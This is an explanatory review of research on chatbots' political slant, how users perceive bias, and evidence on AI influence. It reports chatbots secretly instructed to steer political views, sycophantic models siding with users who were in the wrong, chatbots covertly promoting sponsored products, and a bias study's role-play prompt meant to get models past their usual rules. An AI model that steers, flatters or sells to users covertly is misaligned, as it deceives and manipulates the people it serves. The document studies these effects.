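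All groups of raters gave their highest marks for quality to answers without a slant, but Democrats rated Democratic-leaning answers higher than other people did, and Republicans did the same for Republican-leaning ones. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern for trust. Participants gave a balanced chatbot an average trust rating of 5.49, one that agreed with them 5.17 and one that opposed them 4.56. The opposing chatbot scored significantly below each of the others, although its users tended to praise its reasoning. People can apparently find an argument good and still trust its source less because it opposes their view.

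Ratings like these measure perception, and Hall warns that people may see a correct answer as slanted. He and his co-authors doubt that this explains their results, because most of their questions are about values, and facts cannot settle them. The problem would be more serious for questions about vaccines or climate change. A company that trained its chatbot to score well on perceived neutrality might teach it to sound unsure about well-established facts. Hall has said that he and his colleagues plan to test questions with clear factual answers, and that people might see even a just-the-facts tone as biased.

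### Could the hostile media effect explain the ratings?

People with strong views tend to think that balanced coverage is biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper demonstrated it in 1985 by showing Stanford students television news reports about the 1982 massacre of Palestinians in Beirut. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought the same reports were biased in its favour.

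The effect is an obvious suspect when Republicans complain about chatbots. If it were the whole explanation, however, Democrats should complain that the same answers lean right. Suppose that every rating combines a slant that everyone sees, *s*, with a push from the hostile media effect, *h*, and that positive numbers mean left:

Republican rating = s + h

Democratic rating = s − h

If there were no shared slant, *s* would be zero and the two parties' ratings would be equal and opposite. In a hypothetical case where Republicans rated an answer 30 points to the left and Democrats rated it 10 points to the left, *s* would be 20 and *h* would be 10. For most companies, both parties' real ratings were likewise on the same side of zero, with Republicans' further from it. Media researchers call this a relative hostile media effect. This effect can explain the gap between the parties but not their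 agreement about the direction.

The hostile media effect may not be equally strong in both parties. But any such effect among Democrats would make answers look more right-wing to them, so their ratings would understate the shared slant. Their ratings are therefore more informative than Republicans' ratings. In the late summer test, Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. For the other two, the party gap could explain much more of the slant Republicans saw.

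Raters saw much more slant in OpenAI's answers than in Google's without knowing which was which, so something in the text must have differed. Raters from both parties may also have heard that AI leans left and rated the answers accordingly, since they presumably knew they were reading AI output, but that general expectation can't explain the gap between the two companies. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether the answers differed in their choice of arguments or just in vocabulary that Americans associate with Democrats.

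The hostile media effect is probably stronger in everyday use, because users know whose chatbot they are using. In 2004 Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt found that people on both sides of the debate about genetically modified food saw a text as biased against them when it appeared as a newspaper article, but not as a student's essay. A chatbot with a famous owner and a huge audience is more like the newspaper article than the student's essay.

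### Tests by companies and newspapers

AI companies also test their own models for political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic published such tests in autumn 2025. OpenAI defined five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and presenting political opinions as the model's own. Anthropic measured "even-handedness" by making the same request from opposing political positions and comparing the replies, and it released the test for others to use. Both companies used AI models to score the answers.

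OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. The estimate covers all replies, most of which were about recipes, code and other nonpolitical subjects, so it does not measure how often political replies are biased. It therefore does not necessarily contradict the ratings in the Stanford-led study.

Hall objects to companies grading their own models for political bias. A model may fail to detect a slant it shares, and the public has little reason to accept a company's assessment of its own product. He also reports that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. This difference shows that a model's ratings cannot replace a survey, but it doesn't show which ratings are right, since Hall himself says contested political questions have no objectively unbiased answer.

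In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test with much more striking results. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so 70% of the time. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab, leaned left more often than not. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. The Post's article, as republished by Jewish World Review, says that the model behind ChatGPT answered "nearly every question" with only left-leaning arguments. The percentages are consistent with one answer to each of 30 questions, in which case GPT-5.5 would have given only left-leaning arguments on 24 of them.

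The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to give "the essay" a title. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* describes a replication that got roughly the same results and then removed these restrictions. Its last step also dropped fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

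| Test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A model limited to 30 words has little room to present a second side, so the Post's method partly measured the effect of the word limit. The word "essay" may also have encouraged the models to argue for one position, although the tests of individual sentences were too small to establish this. Some questions also had no plausible conservative answer. Few Republicans want their country to be authoritarian, so a model that rejects authoritarianism is not siding with Democrats.

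But the replication doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is neutral, because an answer can count as presenting both sides even if it mentions one side's argument only to dismiss it. Under stricter scoring, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. The essay's description of ChatGPT's tendency as slight fits the strength of the preference, since only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left-wing, but not how often it appeared. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic did the scoring, so it is open to Hall's objection. On the Post's simpler categories, however, the OpenAI model's labels matched 178 of the newspaper's 180.

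The 30-word limit was somewhat realistic, since people ask for short answers and a voice assistant may give one by default. The Post's result is better evidence of which argument a model gives when it has room for only one than of how ChatGPT usually discusses politics.

Political quizzes restrict a model's answers even further. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave 43 models survey questions with fixed options, such as whether they would "somewhat oppose" using the military at the border. To reduce refusals, they also used a prompt that told the model to play a character free of its usual rules. Most models scored left or centre-left. The character's answers may reveal something about a model, but an ordinary user would never see them.

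In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn et al. (2025) compared the popular Political Compass Test with their own measure, using 88,110 responses from 11 models. They found that the test exaggerated the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5, and that measures of political bias often gave different results when the prompt changed. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions still generally leaned further left than models without that training.

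A chatbot's quiz results can also differ from the impression people get from reading its answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the shift in Washington politics. American raters nevertheless rated Grok's written answers as the furthest left among the major models. The two tests may have used different versions of Grok, but a model can also pick conservative options in a quiz while writing in a way that Americans read as liberal.

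Quizzes make more sense as a test when users ask the chatbot for the same kind of answer. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test of popular chatbots with a candidate quiz from Denmark's 2022 general election. All of them tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice, and they were generally in the centre or to the left of it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote needs to know this, even if the same chatbot would write a balanced essay.

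Users of such a tool may not notice a slant. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) is a study of a chatbot built to give voting advice. Most respondents thought its comparison of parties was balanced, while 9.9% thought it portrayed some parties somewhat more positively and 1.6% thought it portrayed some much more favourably. None of the interviewees could recall a specific example of bias. The Danish test covered different chatbots, so these users may have been right. But they could just as easily have been wrong, because a voter who sees only one comparison of the parties has nothing to check it against.

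The tests provide good evidence that most leading models lean left of centre by the standards of American politics. Surveys, quizzes and written answers all show this lean, although each method has different faults. The evidence for any particular estimate of its size is much weaker, because the word limit, the questions and the scoring rule can change the result by a factor of several.

### Why a few prompts cannot settle the matter

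Users who test a chatbot themselves face the same problems and have far fewer answers to judge from. In the study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, people searched for problems in 551 open-ended conversations and ended up trusting the chatbot more. They mostly tested topics from their everyday lives and used the researchers' tool to flag problems. Those who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag anything.

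The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that participants often looked for obvious failures, such as political favouritism or instructions for a crime. A professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations reassured them. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to build a bomb has passed a test of its safeguards, but it may still give women and men different career advice.

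Even a well-aimed search would usually have been too short. Suppose that a problem appears in one of every ten relevant conversations. The chance of meeting it at least once in *n* conversations is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a problem appears in 10% of conversations, a user has a 19% chance of encountering it in two conversations, roughly the number each participant had. The user would need 22 conversations for a 90% chance. About four out of five participants would therefore have missed the problem. Their 551 conversations together would almost certainly have included it many times, so pooled reports from many users can be useful when a single user's test is not.

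These figures apply to faults visible in a single reply. A bias is a difference between rates, so it takes more replies to detect. For example, Gaba and colleagues gave ChatGPT four story prompts about "a person", such as a person buying a car, and ran each ten times. The main character was "she" in 22 stories and "he" in 15, and had no pronoun in the other three.

If two users had each received one of these stories at random, their characters would have differed in this respect 55% of the time. They could have posted the two screenshots side by side as proof that ChatGPT treated them differently, although it had done nothing of the kind. Even the full set is weak evidence that ChatGPT preferred women. Of the 37 characters with a pronoun, 59% were female. For a share near one half, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

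0.98 / √n

With 37 stories, the margin of error is 16 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 43% to 75%. A model that chose "he" and "she" equally often would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because ten stories from the same prompt may resemble one another. A researcher would need about 194 independent stories to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 60:40 preference.

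People also choose which screenshots to post on social media. Suppose a chatbot's answers lean slightly left or slightly right at random, with equal probability, and 1,000 users each ask five questions. About 31 of them will get five left-leaning answers in a row, and another 31 will get five right-leaning ones. Both groups could honestly report that the chatbot was slanted the same way every time they tried it. The other 938 will get a mix of left-leaning and right-leaning answers, so they will have little reason to post screenshots.

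A screenshot can prove that a chatbot gave a particular answer, provided that it is genuine and shows the whole conversation. This is enough to establish an error or a breach of a rule that should never be broken. To establish a slant, the user would have to fix the questions in advance, include some that could embarrass each side, repeat each one in new conversations and report every answer. Repetition reduces only the uncertainty from chance. If all the questions are about topics where the evidence favours one party, 1,000 repetitions will measure the chatbot's answers to them precisely without showing whether it is slanted.

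Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that people's trust rose partly because they treated the chatbot's replies as deliberate and reasoned, when each was drawn from a range of possible replies. The same belief would explain why screenshots are persuasive. Someone who thinks a reply expresses a considered position would accept one screenshot as evidence of that position and see no reason to ask the same question 20 times.

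### Bias against the user's own group

Members of a group often notice stereotypes that other people miss. Gaba and colleagues interviewed 25 ChatGPT users in 2024. Nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men, and most were in their twenties. Twenty-three said they had come across bias, though some of them had only heard about it from friends or Reddit. One user had asked for a description of a female chief executive and expected it to cover her leadership, but ChatGPT described a "beautiful dress". Another had an androgynous name, which ChatGPT kept replacing with women's names. Some of the other complaints, such as ChatGPT correcting slang, had little to do with unfairness to a group.

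The interviewees then read some of the stories ChatGPT had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person and "a person". Many non-binary participants found the stories about non-binary people condescending and complained that they reduced a character to a struggle with gender. Several women made the same criticism. Men also noticed the emphasis on identity, but two saw nothing wrong, and one called the plot perfect.

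The researchers' own counts support the central complaint. Across 40 stories about non-binary characters, they found 13 references to dealing with misgendering, while the men's troubles were mostly unemployment, rejections and job applications. ChatGPT also associated "resilience" with women more often than with men (27 times against 16), which fits one participant's observation that the women had to win an independence that the men already had. But the researchers counted many words, so a few would differ by chance. The stories also came from GPT-3.5 in February 2024, so the counts are not evidence about current models.

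Another complaint was that ChatGPT would never write about a transgender person unless someone asked it to. None of its 40 stories about "a person" used "they" as a pronoun for the main character, which seems to support part of this complaint. But if a model made one main character in a hundred non-binary, about two in three sets of 40 stories would still have none. Whether the complaint is justified also depends on how often a small group should appear in stories. It might reasonably appear as often as it does in the population, or more often so that its members do not feel invisible, and we cannot choose between these aims by counting pronouns.

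Participants trusted ChatGPT less after the interviews, whereas those in Tolsdorf's study trusted their chatbot more after searching for problems. One reason may be that Gaba and colleagues made bias easier to spot by collecting the stories in advance and, for the job application prompt, showing the versions for all the gender descriptions together. Participants could then see differences they would have missed in a single story. The researchers also mention that an hour of questions about bias may have shown participants what answer they were expected to give. Trust fell most among people with moderate knowledge of bias in language models and hardly changed among those who knew very little or a great deal, but the three groups together had only 25 people, so this pattern is only a suggestion for further research.

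The non-binary participants trusted ChatGPT's performance more than the women did, but they trusted its morality about as little as the women did. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they find that a chatbot writes good cover letters but describes people like them badly.

In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) developed a scale to measure perceived bias and used it to survey 1,343 people in seven Western countries who used chatbots for emotional support. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "The chatbot avoids making biased assumptions about my gender". Other statements concerned the user's religion or culture, sexual orientation and point of view. Lower agreement counted as more perceived bias.

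With the other measured qualities held constant, people who perceived one standard deviation more bias trusted the chatbot 0.11 standard deviations less, on average, and rated its benefits 0.30 standard deviations lower. Perceived privacy had a much stronger link with trust, at 0.49. The link between perceived bias and trust was significant only in Italy and Spain. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest cultural reasons, such as a greater dislike of uncertainty, but did not test them.

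The scale may partly measure general dissatisfaction. All its statements are positive, such as that the chatbot "understands my cultural context". Someone could disagree with this because the chatbot is prejudiced or because it gives vague advice. The researchers also dropped the one statement about whether the chatbot seemed impartial overall, because it was not distinct enough from the other measures. They analysed only people who used chatbots for emotional support, so they would have missed anyone who had stopped doing so after encountering serious bias.

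Amat-Lefort and colleagues warn that perceived bias may differ substantially from measured bias, and recommend comparing the two. The statement about gender shows why they could differ even for attentive users. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job can notice if the reply assumes she is the one who looks after the children, but she can't see whether a man with the same problem would have received bolder advice. To find out, she would have to ask again as a man, often enough to rule out chance.

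## Belief in manipulation compared with evidence of influence

A slanted answer matters most if it changes what somebody thinks or does, which tests of bias do not measure. People who call a chatbot manipulative are usually making a claim about influence of this kind, but they may mean at least four different things:

- **Covert political steering:** the owner secretly instructs the chatbot to push a political view.
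- **Open persuasion:** the chatbot argues for a position, and the user can see that it is arguing.
- **Flattery:** the chatbot agrees with users and praises them, which may keep them coming back. Researchers call this sycophancy.
- **Interface tricks:** the product steers users towards whatever serves the company, for example by recommending a sponsor's goods or dragging out a conversation.

Some of this isn't manipulation in the strict sense, because open persuasion doesn't hide its aim and flattery can result from training without anyone intending it. It also helps to ask separately whether an operator would try each of these, whether users would notice, and whether it would work. An operator may well try something that fails, and a chatbot may influence people in ways nobody planned.

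### How users explain manipulation and whom they blame

*The Siren Song of LLMs* reports interviews with 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29. The researchers showed each participant 11 pairs of replies and asked whether either reply in a pair felt manipulative. One reply in each pair contained a "dark pattern", a term from web design for tricks such as hidden opt-out buttons. The paper uses the term for any manipulative or deceptive chatbot behaviour, intended or not, and even for needlessly long answers.

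Thirty-one of the 34 participants objected when a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting by recommending particular products. Only 19 objected to the needlessly long answer and 17 to excessive flattery, because many took length for thoroughness and praise for politeness. People would probably notice less in ordinary use, where they have no neutral reply for comparison and nobody asks them about manipulation. The overall recognition rate is unclear, because the study reports 83% of all comparisons but also an average of about 7.5 patterns out of 11, which is 68%. Interviewers explained each pattern to anyone who had missed it, so the higher figure may include people who agreed only after the explanation.

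When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. This difference may not be justified, since a model can invent a licence number for the same reason that it invents a reference. Six participants blamed the user for being taken in by flattery.

These judgements depended partly on folk theories about whether the chatbot has a mind. Some participants said it had no inner life but still described its replies as caring or disappointed. *The Siren Song of LLMs* suggests that people who think a chatbot has no intentions may overlook subtle manipulation. The interviews did not test this, but it is plausible, because a chatbot that only predicts text can still follow an instruction to sell something.

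The participants, a small and young group, still preferred the manipulative reply in 18% of the cases where they had recognised the pattern. They did so in eight out of 25 cases for flattery, compared with one out of 31 for product recommendations. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert political steering in everyday chatbot use. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for eight weeks and paid them for each week they held at least ten conversations.

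The 1,422 people in the stealth group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

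The researchers chose basic income to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or AI. An AI company might also want to influence people's views on it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that studies it.

| Movement towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
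|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Position on paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 17 to 25 |

The covert effect was only just statistically significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test. The one-point change on the $1,500 payment could easily be due to chance.

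### Why opportunity limited the effect

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics story in their daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised exposure to 60% by the end. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and it sometimes hedged. Only 44% of the group ever saw it clearly argue the assigned side.

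Most people wanted help with something else. Other political subjects would have given a chatbot even fewer chances to influence people, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

Among those who answered the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of receiving the argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction worked only through those conversations, its average effect on the people it reached was:

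0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. So failing to reach people explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of about five.

Part of the answer is probably that the stealth chatbot made shorter arguments. Its sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. A chatbot answering a question about a household budget can mention basic income, but can't discuss it at length without arousing suspicion. The shortage of openings therefore limited both how much the chatbot could say and how many people it reached.

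Timing also made the open conversation look better. The researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, whereas many people in the stealth group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening within 24 hours of the survey, a group chosen after the fact, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice the overall figure. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

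An earlier pilot on the same service suggests that whether the conversation reaches the subject matters more than whether the chatbot is open about its aim. Researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either secretly argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The covert argument moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as in the main experiment. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income had faded at the same rate, it would have been about 0.2 after three weeks, still well above the covert result.

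Few people seem to have noticed the covert argument. The stealth group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The difference was 0.13 points on a five-point scale, about what would result if one person in eight moved up one point. The stealth group was also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, which Velez and colleagues take as a sign that covert persuasion could drive customers away. But the group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The weekly payments may have kept dissatisfied people from leaving, so the experiment can't show whether they would have left without them.

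### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment tested one restrained instruction about one policy. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised subjects, where people's views are firmer. They also acknowledge that an owner might have more effect by training a slant into the model or having the chatbot draw on biased sources. An owner could also slant answers on many subjects, so that users meet several small nudges a week. The researchers reply, reasonably, that auditors would have more chances to detect such a slant, but this doesn't show that the nudges would fail.

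The effect over longer periods is also untested. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, and people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were not persuaded more. Both results are too imprecise to rule out slow growth, and the 95% interval for the second includes an increase larger than the average effect.

The selection of sources deserves the most attention because it can affect the answer to every political question a user asks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) demonstrates the danger of selective evidence with a puzzle in which people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the rate among those who got their examples from an ordinary GPT model. Examples that fit a person's existing guess make them more confident without bringing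 them closer to the truth.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of small nudges by asking 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, which shifted both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that writers are often unaware of such effects. But these writers were already working on the subject, so the experiment avoided the obstacle that stopped the stealth chatbot.

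### When people are already discussing the subject

Covert slant has had much more influence in experiments that assign participants a topic. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 that had been secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and discussed their plan with the chatbot. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut that of public safety by 6.6.

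The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as security or fairness. Among people with a biased chatbot, 54% noticed the bias. The researchers found no sign that noticing protected them, though the sample was too small to rule out some protection. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) suggests that a warning in advance can help, because people find a chatbot less persuasive after reading that it favours the other party. Fisher and colleagues measured opinions immediately, and the mayor's budget cost participants nothing, so their results are better evidence that people take advice than that they change their politics.

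The evidence for open persuasion is even stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the proposals and researched them in advance, moved people by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat. AI moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

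The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants' judgments of whether a partner had made things up were almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Open persuasion starts to resemble manipulation here, because people can see what the AI is arguing for but can't judge so many claims at once.

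When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The conversations had lasted a median of 14 minutes, which the researchers think would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. This fits the field experiment, since AI can persuade people who spend a quarter of an hour on a subject, but most people don't open a chatbot to debate public policy.

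### Shopping advice

People ask chatbots what to buy, which gives companies a chance to influence their choices. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book. They had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

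| How the service promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

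The second column of figures counts anyone who noticed no bias as 0% accurate, and most people noticed none. When the chatbot argued for unlabelled sponsored books, only 22% of participants reported any bias. In the interviews described above, 91% objected to a chatbot's product recommendations. The studies differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that people who recognise a sales pitch beside a neutral reply may miss one while shopping.

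The chatbots praised the sponsored books and described the alternatives flatly or with reservations. How they described the alternatives was more closely associated with people's choices than the praise was. Users are unlikely to notice an unenthusiastic description of a book they have never heard of.

The purchase was minor, however. More than 60% of participants in every group preferred a dollar to their book. Salvi and colleagues note that those who had received a sales pitch kept their books about as often as the others, and infer that the chatbot had really convinced them. Indifference would explain the result equally well. Someone choosing a mortgage would presumably be harder to steer, but would lose much more if the steering worked.

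### Flattery

There is good evidence that flattery affects people's judgement, though it seems less sinister than secret instructions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

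In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that did not automatically take their side. The flattering chatbot made people rate themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. Yet they trusted it more, rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

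Cheng and colleagues argue that this gives developers little reason to reduce flattery, since training on users' ratings rewards it. Such training can make a chatbot flatter users without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Companies can reduce flattery, and Anthropic reported less of it in Claude Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor, but they have to work against their users' immediate preferences to do so.

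Evidence that flattery keeps people coming back is weaker. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try three versions of a chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants given a flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. These participants were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those given a neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), though they spent no less time with others. But the researchers scheduled the conversations, so the trial could not show whether flattery makes people return by choice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people exchanged about as many messages with an objective chatbot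 as with a very flattering one (3.57 and 3.28 exchanges per discussion).

### Warning people about flattery

A warning should help if people trust flattery because they don't recognise it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this in June with 2,610 people. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might validate users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

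The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's morality by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, its perceived objectivity by 0.11, and people's willingness to return by 0.11 to 0.15. Neither significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the effect on objectivity, and the 95% intervals include reductions of up to about 0.20. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15. By that rule, only the third banner's effect on making amends is negligible, and the other results for the two warnings are inconclusive. But even a reduction of 0.20 standard deviations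 would probably be less than half a point on the seven-point scale, which would undo only part of the one-point rise that Cheng and colleagues found.

The researchers suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, which the labels did not change, or that people think the warning applies to others. The warning was also general, saying that the chatbot might side with people when they were wrong but not whether they had been wrong in this quarrel. Someone who already believed they were right could accept the warning and see no reason to apply it.

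### Which fears are too strong and which too weak

| | Would an operator try it? | Would users notice? | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert political steering | Some have slanted answers, as xAI's and DeepSeek's products show | Few, if the chatbot is restrained | Barely in passing, more when users ask about the subject |
| Open persuasion | Campaigns and charities have an obvious motive | Usually, but not which claims are false | Strongly at first, then much less |
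| Flattery | It can arise without a decision | Often not, and some like it anyway | It makes people surer they are right, but longer use is unproven |
| Commercial steering | Companies need revenue and are testing advertisements | Rarely while shopping | Strongly for a cheap book, untested for large purchases |

It is harder than people fear for a chatbot's owner to quietly change the political views of users who come for help with recipes and spreadsheets. Users notice when a chatbot keeps bringing up politics, as they did with Grok, and a chatbot that rarely does so has few chances to influence them. A company that keeps users by having its chatbot flatter and agree with them also can't easily use it to argue them out of their opinions.

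People seem too relaxed about advice they have asked for. A user who wants a product recommendation, a summary of a policy or a verdict on a quarrel has invited the chatbot to influence them, which the stealth chatbot's users had not. They may also have no firm view yet. People who watch mainly for political intrusions will miss this kind of influence.

A small political effect could still matter in a close election. If 30% of voters used one chatbot and it shifted that group's vote by one percentage point toward one side, the overall result would shift by 0.3 points. The experiment doesn't show that such a shift would occur, because its estimate for the $1,500 payment is compatible with zero, but it doesn't rule one out either. A weak effect also wouldn't excuse an owner who promised neutrality and secretly ordered a slant.

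## What one publicised incident is evidence for

Most people hear about chatbots' worst failures from news stories and screenshots, and few test a chatbot themselves. A single incident can mislead them about how common a fault is, but it can also reveal something about a company that thousands of ordinary conversations would not. How much it should change a person's mind depends on what else could have caused it and whether they would have heard about it anyway.

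### Why single events are so persuasive

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Similarly, a chatbot user can remember one outrageous screenshot more easily than hundreds of dull answers.

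There is good evidence that memorable examples distort judgements of frequency, but the most famous demonstration is weak. In it, Tversky and Kahneman found that people thought letters such as K came first in English words more often than third, when the reverse is true. They tested five consonants, all more common in third place, although most consonants are more common in first place. When Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in German in 1998, how easily examples came to mind did not predict people's estimates.

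In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that an accident can also matter because of what it seems to reveal about future risk. A train crash may kill many people without causing wider alarm, because the public understands trains, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can look like a warning of worse to come. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but did enormous damage to the industry. Slovic's surveys support the claim that people find accidents more informative when a hazard is unfamiliar and dreaded, but they don't show that people interpret those accidents correctly.

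If Slovic is right, chatbot scandals should have less effect as chatbots become familiar. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, predicted that the Grok incident of May 2025 would not slow the growth in chatbot use because "everyone expects it now" (CNBC, *Grok's 'white genocide' auto responses show AI chatbots can be tampered with*, 2025). This is one analyst's opinion, and people may have learned to expect errors without expecting political instructions.

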